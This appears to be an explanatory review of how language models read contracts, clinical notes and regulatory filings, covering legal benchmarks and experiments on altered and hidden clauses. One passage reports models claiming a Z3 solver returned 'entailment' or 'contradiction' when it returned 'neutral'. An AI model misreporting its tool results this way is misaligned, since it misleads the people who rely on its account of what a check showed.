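# Matching the form and misreading the function: language models reviewing contracts, clinical notes and regulatory filings

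## What specialist documents do, and two ways of reading them

People act on contracts, clinical notes and regulatory filings. A company pays because a contract obliges it to, a nurse withholds a drug because a note records an allergy, and an investor sells after reading that a large customer has left. Lawyers, clinicians and compliance staff now use large language models to review, summarise and draft many of these documents. A large language model is a program that has learned from a very large amount of text to predict which words come next.

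Contracts, clinical notes and regulatory filings each follow a strong template, meaning the sections, phrases and usual content that documents of that kind share. A passage's operative effect is the duty, right, clinical fact or disclosure that it establishes, and two passages with nearly the same words can have opposite effects. The template is usually a good guide to the effect, which is why professionals use templates. When it is not, a model can give a fluent answer about the usual contract instead of the one it is reviewing.

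### Duties, findings and disclosures

A contract clause gives somebody a duty or a right. Adams Drafting's *Here's How the "Has a Duty" Test Works* illustrates a drafting rule with the sentence "Acme shall purchase the Shares". Under the rule, "shall" places a duty on the party named as the subject, so Acme must buy. Replacing Acme with another company would move the duty to that company, and replacing "shall" with "may" would give Acme a choice and leave nobody with a duty.

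Many clinical notes have four headings: subjective (what the patient reports), objective (what the examination and tests find), assessment (what the clinician concludes) and plan. In an example from *Novel Note Templates to Enhance Signal and Reduce Noise in Medical Documentation*, a patient reports a headache and poor sleep. The clinician finds normal vital signs and tender temples, puts the headache down to stress and lack of sleep, and recommends an over-the-counter painkiller and a regular bedtime. Findings also include "pertinent negatives", which *Enhancing mental health care* describes as symptoms whose absence the clinician has confirmed, such as hallucinations. The entry "no hallucinations" shows that somebody asked about them, which a blank line would not show.

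A filing discloses facts to a regulator and, through it, to investors. Companies that report to the US Securities and Exchange Commission (SEC) announce major events on a form called the 8-K, usually within four business days. *How to Read an 8-K*, a guide from the SEC's staff, gives the example of a widget maker that sells most of its output to one customer under a long-term agreement. The company must generally report the end of the agreement under Item 1.02 if the customer terminates it early, but need not if it expires on its due date. The companion guide, *How to Read a 10-K/10-Q*, explains that the law also forbids companies to leave out material information needed to keep the rest from misleading readers.

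### Why the same words keep coming back

Deal lawyers "almost universally draft from templates" and edit them to suit the deal, according to *The Value of M&A Drafting*, which analyses 2,141 merger agreements signed between 2000 and 2020. For *Precedent Terms*, Buccola and Hoffman interviewed people who arrange, take out and invest in leveraged loans, a trillion-dollar market in corporate debt. They found that both sides negotiate from recent contracts, treating them as the presumptive baseline and asking "what's market". A default term is the provision that the law or market practice would normally supply, and an off-default clause reverses or departs from it.

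The departure may be a small change in wording. One clause that Buccola and Hoffman discuss stops a borrower from paying later lenders a yield more than 25 basis points (a quarter of a percentage point) above what the first lenders get, unless it raises the first lenders' yield to match. If negotiators change only the 25 to 75, the first lenders carry more risk.

In medicine the template began as a reform. *For Whom the Note Scrolls* recounts that Lawrence Weed, a professor at Yale in the 1950s, thought his trainees' notes chaotic and pressed for a prescribed order. The four headings come from him. Electronic records later made repetition easy. *Length and Redundancy of Outpatient Progress Notes Across a Decade* (Rule, Bedrick and colleagues, 2021) traced the sources of text in notes at one Oregon medical centre. In 2018 clinicians typed only 29.4% of the text, while software templates supplied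 55.9% and copying 14.7%. Rule and colleagues warn that templates can also insert normal examination findings that no one observed. *Prevalence and Sources of Duplicate Information in the Electronic Medical Record* (Steinkamp, Kantrowitz and Airan-Javia, 2022) found that 50.1% of the words in some 104 million notes duplicated earlier documentation.

Annual reports are repetitive because SEC rules fix the order of topics: business, risk factors, legal proceedings and so on. But the SEC also adopted *Modernization of Regulation S-K Items 101, 103, and 105* (2020) to discourage repetition and immaterial disclosure, and, according to the National Law Review, hoped for fewer generic risk factors.

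Text of this sort is easy to predict. After "indemnify, defend and hold", the next word is almost always "harmless", and a model that has seen thousands of contracts will learn this. A rare "not" that reverses a familiar sentence is one word among thousands, so misjudging it adds little to a model's training loss. *Embers of Autoregression* (2023) predicted that models trained this way would do better when the right answer is probable text, even in tasks where probability ought to be irrelevant, and the prediction held. *Levels of Analysis for Large Language Models* (2025) cites a simple cipher that GPT-4 decoded correctly 51% of the time when the hidden message was a likely sentence and 13% when it was an unlikely string of words. McCoy, Yao and colleagues (2024), in *When a language model is optimized for reasoning*, found that OpenAI's o1, trained to reason at length before answering,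 improved on earlier models but still did better with probable text. Newer models have since replaced both, so the figures illustrate a tendency rather than current error rates.

Models learn grammatical patterns as well as phrases. *Detection and Measurement of Syntactic Templates in Generated Text* (2024) identified 35 recurring sequences of parts of speech in film-review summaries by the open model OLMo, and found 33 of them in its training data. Such a pattern can override meaning. In *Learning the Wrong Lessons*, Shaib, Suriyakumar and colleagues (2025) gave OLMo-2 models extra training on sentences in which each subject area had its own grammatical pattern. The largest model then completed facts correctly 93% of the time, whether the researchers replaced key words with synonyms or antonyms. When they used a pattern from a different subject area, accuracy on the synonym version fell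 to 42%. Random words in the same grammatical slots reduced accuracy to 13%, so the model still relied partly on meaning. The researchers deliberately built the link between pattern and subject into the training data, so the experiment shows that models can learn this shortcut, but not how often a commercial model uses it when reading a contract.

### One indemnity, two readers

The practical way to tell the two kinds of reading apart is by the reader's behaviour. Form-matching means answering from how such documents usually look or read rather than from the content of the one at hand. Functional understanding means that a reader's answers change when the operative effect changes and stay the same when only the wording does. (Philosophers dispute whether that is all there is to understanding.) Testing for functional understanding therefore requires two kinds of edit. An effect-changing edit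 is a small alteration that changes the operative effect, such as deleting "not". An effect-preserving edit rewords the passage without changing its effect.

An indemnity makes a good example. It is a promise by one party to cover certain losses of another, typically losses from a claim by an outsider. Suppose that a Supplier (the Indemnifying Party) maintains equipment in the offices of a Customer (the Indemnified Party), and their contract reads:

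> Subject to Section 9, the Indemnifying Party shall indemnify the Indemnified Party against all third-party claims arising out of the Services, except to the extent that a claim arises out of the Indemnified Party's negligence.

Section 9 caps each party's total liability at $200,000. The exception at the end is a standard carve-out. Thomson Reuters' *Indemnification clauses in commercial contracts* gives a common formulation that likewise excludes claims arising from the Indemnified Party's negligence. Sample wording from Santa Clara County, reproduced by the National Academies Press, similarly has a sponsor protect the county except where the county is at fault.

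Changing one word makes the carve-out end with "the Indemnifying Party's negligence" but leaves the clause's length, rhythm and vocabulary the same. If a visitor trips on a loose floor panel, sues the Customer and wins $500,000, what does the Supplier owe under the indemnity?

| How the carve-out ends | The Supplier's technician left the panel loose | The Customer's employee left the panel loose |
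|---|---|---|
| "the Indemnified Party's negligence" (original) | $200,000 | Nothing |
| "negligence on the part of the Indemnified Party" (effect-preserving edit) | $200,000 | Nothing |
| "the Indemnifying Party's negligence" (effect-changing edit) | Nothing | $200,000 |

The edit moves the cost of the technician's carelessness from the Supplier to the Customer. The table covers only the indemnity, and the Customer may have other claims against the Supplier. A reader with functional understanding gives the answers in the table, while a form-matching reader gives the top row's answers all three times, because each party normally pays for its own carelessness.

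That reader gets four of the six answers right, and on ordinary contracts it might get nearly all of them right. A correct answer about the original clause is therefore very weak evidence of comprehension. The middle row guards against the opposite mistake. A reader that changed its answer whenever any word changed would pass the bottom row but fail the middle one. *LexFlip* (2026) tests automatic measures of whether legal text has kept its meaning, using one-word swaps such as the French for "must" to the French for "may". It still lacks a control with harmless paraphrases, a limitation noted in the paper.

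Unchanged answers also need careful interpretation. *TenetBench* (2026) tests whether a model that judges breaches of professional ethics codes reads the clause it is applying. The verdict became "not violated" in roughly nine out of ten cases when the researchers substituted a clause from another profession's code, and in about two out of three when they substituted a different clause from the same code. Some of the unchanged verdicts may be correct, because the new clause may happen to apply. With the indemnity, an unchanged answer must be wrong, because the right answer has to flip.

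According to Thomson Reuters, cover for a party's own negligence is lawful but unusual in commercial contracts, and mostly confined to industries such as construction. A good lawyer would therefore report what the words do, as in the bottom row, and also ask whether anyone intended that effect.

The opening phrase matters as much as the carve-out. "Subject to Section 9" means the cap prevails. If the clause began "Notwithstanding Section 9", the Supplier would owe the full $500,000 wherever the table shows $200,000. ACC Docket's *Contracts Corner*, written for in-house lawyers, advises reading an indemnity together with the limits on liability elsewhere in the contract, because courts generally treat liability as unlimited unless the parties have agreed otherwise.

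### People match forms too

Humans can be careless with these documents too. In *Concordance Between Electronic Clinical Documentation and Physicians' Observed Behavior*, Berdahl, Moran and colleagues (2019) had observers shadow nine trainee emergency physicians through 180 patient visits, then compared the notes with what had happened. Counting by body system, the observers could confirm only 53.2% of the physical examinations that the notes documented in checkable terms. For the "review of systems", a run through symptoms organ by organ, recordings confirmed 38.5%. In more than half of the notes, the physicians had used a stock statement that all other systems were negative.

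The physicians seem to have relied on the template most for the examinations that mattered least. For patients with abdominal or urinary complaints, the observers could not confirm 27 of 33 documented ear, nose and throat examinations, compared with 3 of 55 examinations of the abdomen or genitals. *Reasoning as Pattern Matching* (2026) proposes that everyday reasoning, in both people and language models, works by matching patterns. If so, the behavioural test applies to lawyers as well as models, because both should be judged by whether their matching responds to the detail that changes a document's effect.

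### Errors with other causes

A wrong answer about the indemnity can have causes other than form-matching. The reader might invent something, such as a $1 million insurance requirement that appears nowhere in the contract. It might not know the law. In California, an indemnity carries an implied duty to defend the other party in court unless the contract expressly excludes it, as ACC Docket notes, so a reader could parse every word correctly and still be wrong about who pays the legal bills. Or the reader might never have seen Section 9. Many commercial systems use retrieval-augmented generation (RAG), in which a search program picks out passages and the model answers from those, so the model cannot apply the cap if the search misses it.

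These causes call for different remedies, and published error rates often mix them. *How Much Do Legal RAG Systems Still Hallucinate?* (2026) examined eight legal systems and found that the weakest ones, built on a small Llama 3 model, could hallucinate in nearly half of their responses. Butler and Butler (2026) tried to separate the causes in *Legal RAG Bench*, using 100 questions on the criminal law of Victoria, Australia. The best search program found the right passage for 86% of the questions, against 52% and 53% for its two rivals. Correct answers rose from about three quarters to 94%, so better search removed most of the errors. Butler and Butler's company, Isaacus, makes the winning program.

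Their sorting rule always checks first whether the retrieved text supports the answer. If it doesn't, the answer counts as a hallucination. A supported but wrong answer counts as a retrieval error if the right passage was missing and as a reasoning error if it was present. This order makes form-matching hard to classify correctly. A model that read the altered indemnity and still concluded that the Supplier must pay for its technician would probably be classified as hallucinating, since nothing in the text supports the answer, although its mistake was to misread a clause it had been given.

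### How evaluators keep score

Some tests use planted errors, which are mistakes that researchers put into a document to see whether a reviewer finds them. An error may be an omission, which leaves out something needed, or a commission, which wrongly adds or changes something. Suppose a contract contains 20 errors and a reviewer flags ten passages, eight of them correctly. Precision, the share of flagged passages that are errors, is 80%, and recall, the share of errors that the reviewer flagged, is 40%.

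Scoring also requires an answer key, the labels or reference documents that evaluators treat as correct. In *Evaluating large language models for clinical note processing*, six clinical experts labelled the notes, and the majority label served as the answer key. Answer keys can be wrong, however. Butler and Butler reviewed the legal questions in Humanity's Last Exam, a test for AI models, and judged most of them inappropriate, poorly framed or mislabelled.

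Inter-rater agreement is how often evaluators give the same verdict. The raw figure can overstate how consistent they are, because some agreement occurs by chance. Two reviewers who each approve 90% of clauses at random will agree 82% of the time (0.9 × 0.9 + 0.1 × 0.1). Cohen's kappa corrects for this by dividing the agreement above chance by the maximum possible agreement above chance. In this case, reviewers with 91% raw agreement would score (0.91 − 0.82) / (1 − 0.82), or 0.5.

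Because experts are expensive, many researchers use an LLM judge, a language model that grades or checks another model's output. Butler and Butler used GPT-5.2 to grade answers from two models, one of which was GPT-5.2 itself. After an internal review, they reported that it was 99% accurate as a judge.

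## What the standard contract benchmarks measure

Much of the testing of language models on contracts uses two collections of labelled documents from 2021, CUAD and ContractNLI. CUAD tests whether a model can find clauses, which it can often do without working out who owes what. ContractNLI tests whether a model can decide what a contract provides. This is closer to reading the contract, but a model that knows what such contracts usually provide can get most of the answers right from that knowledge alone.

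### Finding a clause

*CUAD* (Hendrycks, Burns and colleagues, 2021) contains 510 commercial contracts that companies had filed with the SEC. It covers 41 categories that lawyers look for in a review, such as governing law, non-compete and cap on liability. Law students with 70 to 100 hours of training labelled some 13,000 passages, and experienced lawyers checked their work. A model receives the contract and a short description of one category, and must mark the passages that belong to it. On average a category covers about 0.25% of a contract, so the model must search through mostly irrelevant text. Hendrycks and colleagues describe finding clauses as the lowest level of contract review, and advising a client on what the clauses mean for its business as the highest. They did not try to test the highest level.

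Many category descriptions are questions, such as whether the contract caps liability, but models are scored on the passage they select. The dataset also contains yes/no answers, which the published results don't use. A model can therefore mark a liability cap correctly without identifying its amount or whom it protects. Some categories require closer reading. For example, "Uncapped Liability" is separate from "Cap on Liability" and includes clauses that lift the limit for only one kind of breach.

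An extract counts as correct if its Jaccard coefficient with the labelled passage is at least 0.5. The coefficient is the number of distinct words the two passages share, divided by the number of distinct words across both. When the strongest model of 2021 was adjusted to find 80% of the labelled passages, 44% of the passages it marked were correct. *LexGLUE* (2021), a collection of legal language tests, left CUAD out because scores were very low and the labels seemed to need revisiting. The labels for a contract's parties, for instance, varied from a bare company name to a longer phrase.

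### An extract without its exception

Take the contract between the Supplier and the Customer again, and suppose that its liability cap, Section 9, reads in full:

> Each party's total liability arising out of or in connection with this Agreement, whether in contract, tort or otherwise, shall not exceed $200,000, except for breach of Section 12 (Confidentiality).

The Supplier's technician leaks the Customer's files, in breach of Section 12, and the Customer suffers a recoverable loss of $900,000. The cap does not apply, so the Supplier owes all of it.

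Suppose the answer key marks the whole sentence, and a model returns everything up to "$200,000". CUAD's measure ignores punctuation, capitals and repeated words, so the sentence has 27 distinct words and the extract has 21 of those. The overlap is 21/27, or 0.78, which easily counts as a match, but a lawyer relying on the extract would put the Supplier's liability $700,000 too low. Another model returns the whole sentence and the two after it, which add 30 distinct words. Its overlap is 27/57, or 0.47, which counts as a miss, although the extract contains everything the lawyer needs for the right answer.

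The measure also ignores word order, so "The Supplier shall indemnify the Customer" overlaps perfectly with "The Customer shall indemnify the Supplier". Leaving "not" out of Section 9 would still give 26/27, or 0.96. A chatbot that writes out its answer can make changes like these, whereas the models of 2021 could only choose where in the contract an extract began and ended.

*ContractEval* (Liu, Li and colleagues, 2025) tested 19 models on CUAD's 4,128 test questions about 102 contracts. It used a different rule, counting an extract as correct only if it contains all of the labelled text. Under this rule, the shortened version of Section 9 fails and the padded one passes.

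However, the rule does not penalise padding at all. Only about 30% of the questions have an answer in the contract, so a program that always returned the entire contract would find every labelled clause but be wrong on the other 70% of questions. Its precision would be 0.30 and its recall 1. Its F1, the harmonic mean of the two, would be 0.46, higher than nine of the 19 models achieved. On F2, which gives recall more weight, it would score about 0.68 and tie with the best model, GPT-4.1 mini. Liu and colleagues report word overlap separately, which would reveal such a program. GPT-4.1 mini had a headline F1 of 0.644, but its average overlap with the labelled passages was 0.435.

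The results by category are more informative. GPT-4.1 mini scored around 0.9 on governing law and the names of the parties. Both it and Gemma 3 12B, the other model Liu and colleagues examined by category, scored close to zero on "Uncapped Liability". The exception in Section 9 belongs to that category, so a model may be good at finding caps and still miss the cases where they don't apply. The low scores could also have a cause other than misreading. Both models scored near zero on the notice period for stopping a renewal too, which suggests that they have trouble with rare categories in general.

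### Deciding what a contract provides

Koreeda and Manning (2021), in *ContractNLI*, objected that tasks like CUAD's show which terms are present but not what they state. They collected 607 non-disclosure agreements (NDAs), in which a party promises to keep information secret, and wrote 17 statements to test against each. One statement is that the recipient may share some of the information with its employees. For each statement, the model decides whether the contract entails it, contradicts it or does not mention it, and points to the supporting text. Recognising the type of clause is not enough, because two NDAs can contain the same type and require opposite answers.

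Always giving the most common answer to each statement, without reading the contract, scores 67.4%. A simple classifier that counted words and ignored their order reached 73.3%. Koreeda and Manning's system, built on the language model BERT and trained on 423 labelled NDAs, reached 87.5%. When they replaced each statement with an arbitrary symbol, so that the model never saw its wording, accuracy fell only to 84.9%. The model was still using the contract, since training had taught it what to look for when it saw each symbol. But it was largely treating the statements as 17 fixed categories, so its high score is little evidence of how it would handle a new statement.

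Exceptions caused the most revealing errors. An NDA may forbid disclosure to anyone and then add "except its employees", which reverses the answer about employees. Koreeda and Manning separated cases where a statement's usual answer was right from cases where the less common one was. When the usual answer was right, accuracy was at least 90%, with or without an exception. When the less common answer was right, accuracy was 77% without an exception and 40% with one in the same passage. When the exception was in a different part of the contract, the model got none of these cases right, against 72% without one. A model that matched form would be expected to make these errors. However, the model is long out of date, and the figures rest on a handful of cases, because the analysis used 61 contracts and the less common answer was rarely correct where there was an exception.

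### The contract tasks in LegalBench

*LegalBench* (Guha, Nyarko and colleagues, 2023) combines 162 legal tasks, including 38 from CUAD, 14 from ContractNLI and 34 from MAUD, a dataset of merger agreements. In these contract tasks, models receive excerpts instead of whole contracts, so they no longer have to search for the relevant text. The CUAD tasks only require deciding whether a clause is of a given type. Guha and colleagues class them as topic classification and the ContractNLI tasks as entailment. The MAUD tasks are multiple-choice questions about what an excerpt provides.

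| Task | Input | Output | Scoring | Is recognising the clause type enough? |
|---|---|---|---|---|
| CUAD | Contract and category | Passages | Word overlap of at least 0.5 | Mostly |
| ContractEval | Contract and category | Quoted text, or "no related clause" | Must contain all the labelled text | Mostly |
| ContractNLI | Whole NDA and 17 statements | Entailed, contradicted or not mentioned, with evidence | Accuracy | No, but the usual answer is right two times in three |
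| LegalBench, from CUAD | Clause and category | Yes or no | Balanced accuracy | Yes, for most categories |
| LegalBench, from ContractNLI | Excerpt and statement | Whether the excerpt fits the statement | Balanced accuracy | No |
| LegalBench, from MAUD | Excerpt and question | Multiple choice | Balanced accuracy | No |

Balanced accuracy is the average of a model's accuracy on each possible answer. If 90 of 100 NDAs allow sharing with employees, a model that always answers yes has an accuracy of 90% but a balanced accuracy of 50%, because it is right about all of the permissive contracts and none of the others. A model therefore gains much less by guessing the usual term. But balanced accuracy on questions about a clause's type still doesn't measure whether a model understands the clause's effect, and a LegalBench average combines both kinds of question. GPT-4's 2023 average of 75.2% on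 "interpretation", for example, covered 118 tasks of both kinds.

In a different part of LegalBench, models apply a legal rule to a set of facts. The graders noticed that some correct explanations did little more than restate the rule, so they separately marked whether each explanation made the inferences that the facts required. GPT-3.5's explanations were free of errors 58.5% of the time but contained the necessary analysis only 44.2% of the time. GPT-4 did better on both measures and had a smaller gap between them (82.2% and 79.7%).

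### The comparison with junior lawyers

*Better Call GPT, Comparing Large Language Models Against Lawyers* (Martin, Whitehouse and colleagues, 2024) is a well-known early comparison of language models with human reviewers. The researchers all worked for Onit, a legal software company. Models and human reviewers checked ten procurement contracts against a client's requirements, and the majority view of senior lawyers served as the answer key. In deciding whether the contracts met the requirements, a late-2023 version of GPT-4 had an F-score of 0.87, compared with 0.86 for junior lawyers and 0.87 for outsourced reviewers. In locating the relevant text, the same model scored 0.69, junior lawyers 0.67 and outsourced reviewers 0.77.

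This tested a clause's effect, because a clause of the right type could still fail the client's requirement. The test was small, and the senior lawyers agreed with one another less than the juniors did. The errors that Martin and colleagues printed are more informative than the totals. One requirement was written consent for any publicity. The contract said so, and then continued "provided, however," that one party could use the other's name and logo in customer lists without consent. Claude 2.1 reported that the clause met the requirement. Its answer ignored the exception, which the shortened extract of Section 9 also leaves out.

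All the models in that comparison are now obsolete. Newer benchmarks such as CLAUSE and ContractScrub have models look for defects in a contract. Two studies from 2026 returned to ContractNLI with newer models, one to examine the answer key and the other to examine the stability of the answers.

### When the answer key accepts an assumption

Wang, Wong-Toropainen and colleagues (2026), in *Know Your Limits*, relabelled 400 ContractNLI examples under a strict logical rule, by which a passage entails a statement only if the passage cannot be true while the statement is false. This changed 109 labels, 89 of them to "neutral", meaning that the passage does not settle whether the statement is true. In one example, the passage limits the use of information to the purpose for which it was disclosed, and the statement limits it to the purposes stated in the agreement. Strictly, the passage entails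 the statement only if the agreement states the purpose of the disclosure, though many lawyers would accept the entailment anyway. Even two annotators using the strict rule agreed on only 81% of the labels (a kappa of 0.63), and most of their disagreements were about whether a statement was entailed or neutral.

Wang and colleagues added variants of some examples and tested five models in three ways. Each model first classified the examples directly. Then it translated each passage and statement into logical formulas and classified those itself, simulating a solver. Finally, the researchers ran the formulas through Z3, a program that checks whether a set of logical statements can all be true together. A model that always answered "neutral" would have scored 48%.

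| Model | Direct answer | Model classifies its own formulas | Z3 classifies the formulas |
|---|---|---|---|
| Claude Sonnet 4.6 | 63.1% | 83.0% | 74.5% |
| DeepSeek-V3.2 | 68.4% | 64.2% | 45.3% |
| GPT-OSS-120B | 66.0% | 65.3% | 60.3% |
| Qwen2.5-72B | 65.1% | 69.1% | 48.3% |
| Llama 3.1 8B | 55.9% | 58.6% | 42.1% |

When answering directly, all five models erred most often by calling a statement entailed when the passage left it open. They did this in 12% to 30% of all examples, although the prompt told them to rely on the passage alone. A model that filled gaps with the usual terms of an NDA would make this error, but so would an experienced lawyer reading in the ordinary way, and the original annotators had made it in 71 of the 400 examples. The score does not separate these two ways of reading, because what counts as an error depends on which assumptions the answer key allows.

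The formulas were not conclusive either. In one case, a model translating a clause about returning materials added permissions and surviving obligations that the clause did not contain, though it had been invited to spell out assumptions from the legal context. Z3's low scores are partly due to broken code. After three rounds of repair, more than a quarter of Llama's programs were still unusable, while none of Claude's were.

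Models also often reported "entailment" or "contradiction" as a solver's result when running the code gave "neutral". Wang and colleagues call this "scope laundering", and found rates from 15.3% for GPT-OSS-120B to 52.5% for Qwen (28.6% excluding unusable code). Some of these answers matched the answer key, so a correct label accompanied by a formal derivation is poor evidence that the model used the derivation to reach it.

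### The same score from different answers

*Same Scores, Different Decisions* (Zhang, Chen and colleagues, 2026) reports the most recent results, from running ten models on ContractNLI's test contracts in September 2026. Accuracy ranged from 74.2% for the small Qwen-3.5-4B to 83.2% for Gemini 3.1 Pro. GPT-6 Astra scored 81.8% and Claude Sonnet 5 82.4%.

All of them are below the 87.5% that Koreeda and Manning's BERT system reached on the same test in 2021, and even below the 84.9% it reached with the statements hidden. BERT is unlikely to have understood the contracts better. It had trained on hundreds of contracts labelled by the same annotation project, led by a computational linguist with help from crowd workers, and could learn where those annotators drew the line between "entailed" and "not mentioned", while the newer models worked from a prompt. More than a quarter of the labels that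 Wang and colleagues re-examined changed under a stricter rule, so some of the missing 17 points or so probably reflect disagreement with the answer key. How many is unknown, because Zhang and colleagues did not have lawyers review the errors.

The main experiment kept the contract and the statement fixed and changed only the request. The model saw the statement either alone or among all 17, and answered it alone, first or last. Each of the four versions ran three times, giving twelve answers for each of 30 statements, with one statement per contract. The right answer never changed, so a model with functional understanding should have given it every time.

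Similar totals hid differences in individual answers. GPT-5.6 Terra gave 75 correct answers out of 90 with each of two versions of the request, but seven answers changed between versions: three from wrong to right, three from right to wrong, and one from one wrong answer to another. Some of this was randomness, since answers to the same statements also varied when the request stayed the same. Qwen-3.5-9B and Jev, a cheap system that picks from listed choices, had almost equal accuracy over all twelve answers to each statement, at 79.2% and 79.4%, but Jev was right every time on 23 of the 30 statements and Qwen on only 18.

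Consistent answers were not always correct, however. GPT-6 Astra gave the same answer all twelve times on 28 statements, but six of those answers were wrong according to the answer key. Claude Sonnet 5 was consistent on 25 statements and wrong on one of them. Asking again doesn't help when a model makes the same error every time, and in a follow-up with four of the models, taking the majority vote of three answers changed accuracy by about one percentage point at most.

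None of this shows whether a model notices a change in the contract itself. Testing that would require paired scoring, which gives credit only when the model gets both the original and an altered version right. The follow-up, which added one statement from each of the other 93 test contracts, does show that models can fail in different ways. When the contract contradicted the statement, Jev was right 92% of the time and Claude Sonnet 5 was right 66% of the time. When the contract did not mention it, Jev was right 60% of the time and Claude 85%. Only 13 of the 93 statements were contradictions, so the exact figures are uncertain. Still, a company checking its NDAs for forbidden terms might reasonably prefer Jev, even though its overall accuracy was 75% and Claude's was 85%. A company checking for missing protections would do better with Claude.

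## When a contract departs from the usual terms

On ContractNLI, a model can answer two-thirds of the questions correctly by giving the usual term of a non-disclosure agreement and ignoring the agreement under review. A model that does this will fail on off-default clauses, where the parties agreed to something unusual. *Generative Gap Filling* (Arbel and Hoffman, 2026) reports the most detailed experiments on such clauses. The two law professors took real contracts, hid a negotiated clause, and asked people and language models to predict its terms.

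The researchers were interested in courts, which sometimes have to supply a term that the parties left out. Scholars have long assumed that the rest of the contract gives a judge little evidence of what the missing term would have been, and they disagree about whether language models should help find it. By hiding a clause that the parties did write, researchers can check answers against the original. They can also compare two ways of reaching the right answer, using the rest of the contract and using knowledge of what such contracts usually provide.

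### Three disputes over a hidden clause

In the first contract, an agency booked a Chicago rapper for a European tour at a fee of $40,000. The hidden clause gave the agency its commission even if the show did not take place, unless the agency's own gross negligence prevented it. In the dispute, the artist slipped, got hurt and cancelled. Readers chose between full commission, partial commission, no commission because there was no fee to take it from, and no commission because an emergency voids all payment obligations.

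The second contract was between an injured worker and a law firm, which would take 33.3% of any money recovered before a complaint was filed and 40% of any recovered afterwards. A day after signing, the worker accepted $60,000 from the employer without consulting the firm. Under the hidden clause, a client who settled without the lawyers' knowledge or consent owed the full percentage, about $20,000 here.

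In the third, a tea company has agreed to buy all its plastic bottles of certain types from one manufacturer. It writes that it expects to need about 110,000 extra bottles for a marketing campaign. The manufacturer makes the bottles and stores them for months, but the tea company then refuses to take them. The hidden clause lets the manufacturer deliver and invoice stock it holds because of a purchase order or a forecast, so the tea company has to pay.

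Readers saw the whole contract except the hidden clause and picked one of four answers, so guessing would score 25%. Those who answered correctly got a second question about a detail of the clause. The readers were 465 members of the public, 77 law students, and 48 lawyers and judges with a median of 18.5 years in practice. Six language models, among the strongest available when the study began, did the same task twenty times each, without the internet or other tools. Anthropic, OpenAI and Google have since released stronger models.

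Averaged over the three disputes, lay readers were right 55% of the time, lawyers 59% and the models 88%. Law students did slightly better than lay readers, though the differences between the human groups were not statistically significant. Claude Opus 4.6 made no errors. GLM 5.1, the weakest model, scored 70%, higher than every human group. On the stricter test of getting both questions right, the models scored 54% and people about 26%.

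### The lawyers and the bottles

The lawyers lost their lead in the bottle dispute. *Contract MadLibs*, Hoffman's summary of the study for general readers, reports that they scored 37.5%, against 61.6% for lay readers. Most of the lawyers who got it wrong answered that the tea company owed nothing without a signed purchase order. Their comments showed that they had thought about the question and believed this was the industry default. It may well be, but these parties had agreed otherwise, and lay readers had no such expectation to mislead them.

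The answer key for this dispute is debatable. The hidden clause also covers stock held for more than three months, and one of the answers marked wrong was that the tea company must pay because the manufacturer had held the bottles for a long time. Arbel and Hoffman concede that this answer is tempting, but prefer the one about the forecast because the forecast led the manufacturer to make the bottles. A reader who chose the answer about long-held stock may still have predicted the clause quite well, unlike the lawyers who thought that nothing was due.

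The models were right about the bottles in 84 of 120 runs (70%), about the same as lay readers. The second question asked what price the manufacturer could charge. Under the hidden clause, the manufacturer could choose between the current market price, $8,950, and the cost of raw materials plus storage, $6,400. None of the 84 runs gave this answer, while people did much better on the question. In 81 of the 84, the model chose the original contract price, $8,516, which appears in Section 1 of the agreement.

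Arbel and Hoffman suggest that the conspicuous price in Section 1 distracted the models from the right answer, and they take this failure as a sign that models do not simply recite boilerplate. That inference is weak. A seller left with goods that are hard to resell would normally demand the contract price anyway, so a model that relied on the default term would have made the same choice as one that relied on Section 1. The 84 runs are repeated answers by six models to a single question, so they show that the models made this mistake consistently, but not how often they would get other price terms wrong.

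### Answering from the title alone

To find out how much the models had needed the contract, the researchers ran the test again with only its title, telling the models that a user had forgotten to attach the document. Accuracy fell from 88% to 68%. After an allowance for guessing, the share of the models' advantage that survived without the text was:

(68 − 25) / (88 − 25) = 43/63 = 0.68

This agrees with Arbel and Hoffman's own estimate. They attribute around two thirds of the models' success to general expectations about deals and one third to the language of the particular contract. Hoffman also puts the first share at "maybe two-thirds". Without the allowance for guessing, the share from general expectations would be 68/88, or 77%.

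None of the three contracts fits this average. Without the contract, the models did at least as well as with it in the fee and bottle disputes, but their accuracy dropped almost to chance in the rapper's case. "Two thirds" therefore mostly reflects the fact that two of the three contracts were predictable, and a different selection could easily have given a different fraction.

The 68% is also a poor measure of how much a model relies on a contract it has been given, because it mainly reflects how ordinary the deals were. A lawyer who knows the trade well and never puts the usual terms ahead of the contract's text would still be right about every ordinary deal without seeing the contract, so she too would keep most of her accuracy.

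The rapper's contract is the best evidence in the experiment that models read the text. Readers could see another section of it, which stated that "A cancellation does not affect the right of Agency to Commission." This comes close to giving the answer, though it leaves open how much commission is due and does not mention gross negligence. The leading models answered correctly more than 90% of the time, compared with 32% of lay readers. Since the models were near chance without the contract, they must have used what was in it. But they may not have had a strong expectation to overcome, so this result does not show what happens when the text conflicts with a familiar default.

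### Reversing the deal

A third version of the test came closer to creating such a conflict. The researchers used a model to help rewrite each contract to favour the opposite side, such as the seller instead of the buyer. They kept the questions and possible answers the same, and accuracy fell to 60%.

According to Hoffman, when the document changes, the models change their prediction "to one that's incorrect". This implies that the researchers scored the answers against the original clause, even though the contract around it now pointed the other way. If so, the fall from 88% to 60% is evidence in the models' favour, because it shows that some answers changed with the text. The remaining 60% of answers did not change. Arbel and Hoffman themselves call the models "excessively obstinate" in this test.

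Given only the title, the models gave the original answer 68% of the time. Adding the original contract raised that to 88%, while adding a whole contract written in the opposite direction lowered it only to 60%. Some of the unchanged answers may have been reasonable, since a contract can favour the seller overall and still contain a clause that favours the buyer. But the 60% does not measure the models' accuracy on the reversed deals. Arbel and Hoffman still use it, together with a similar figure for off-default clauses, as a working estimate of accuracy on unusual contracts, though only the off-default figure supports that estimate.

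### Clauses that reverse the default

That second figure comes from a larger test, for which the researchers collected 119 commercial contracts from SEC filings, nearly all from 2025 and 2026, and hid one important clause in each. A model from outside the panel wrote the disputes and the four possible answers. The six models were right 87% of the time, with individual scores between 84% and 92%. The models are unlikely to have remembered the contracts, because GPT-5.4 and Claude Opus 4.6 did as well on the 112 filed after their training ended as on the whole set.

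Accuracy was highest for heavily templated documents, at 98% for promissory notes and 95% for credit facilities. It was 76% for employment agreements, 67% for registration rights (an investor's right to have shares registered for public sale) and 61% for indemnification provisions. Some of these categories probably contain only a few contracts, but one would expect this pattern if the models rely on standard terms.

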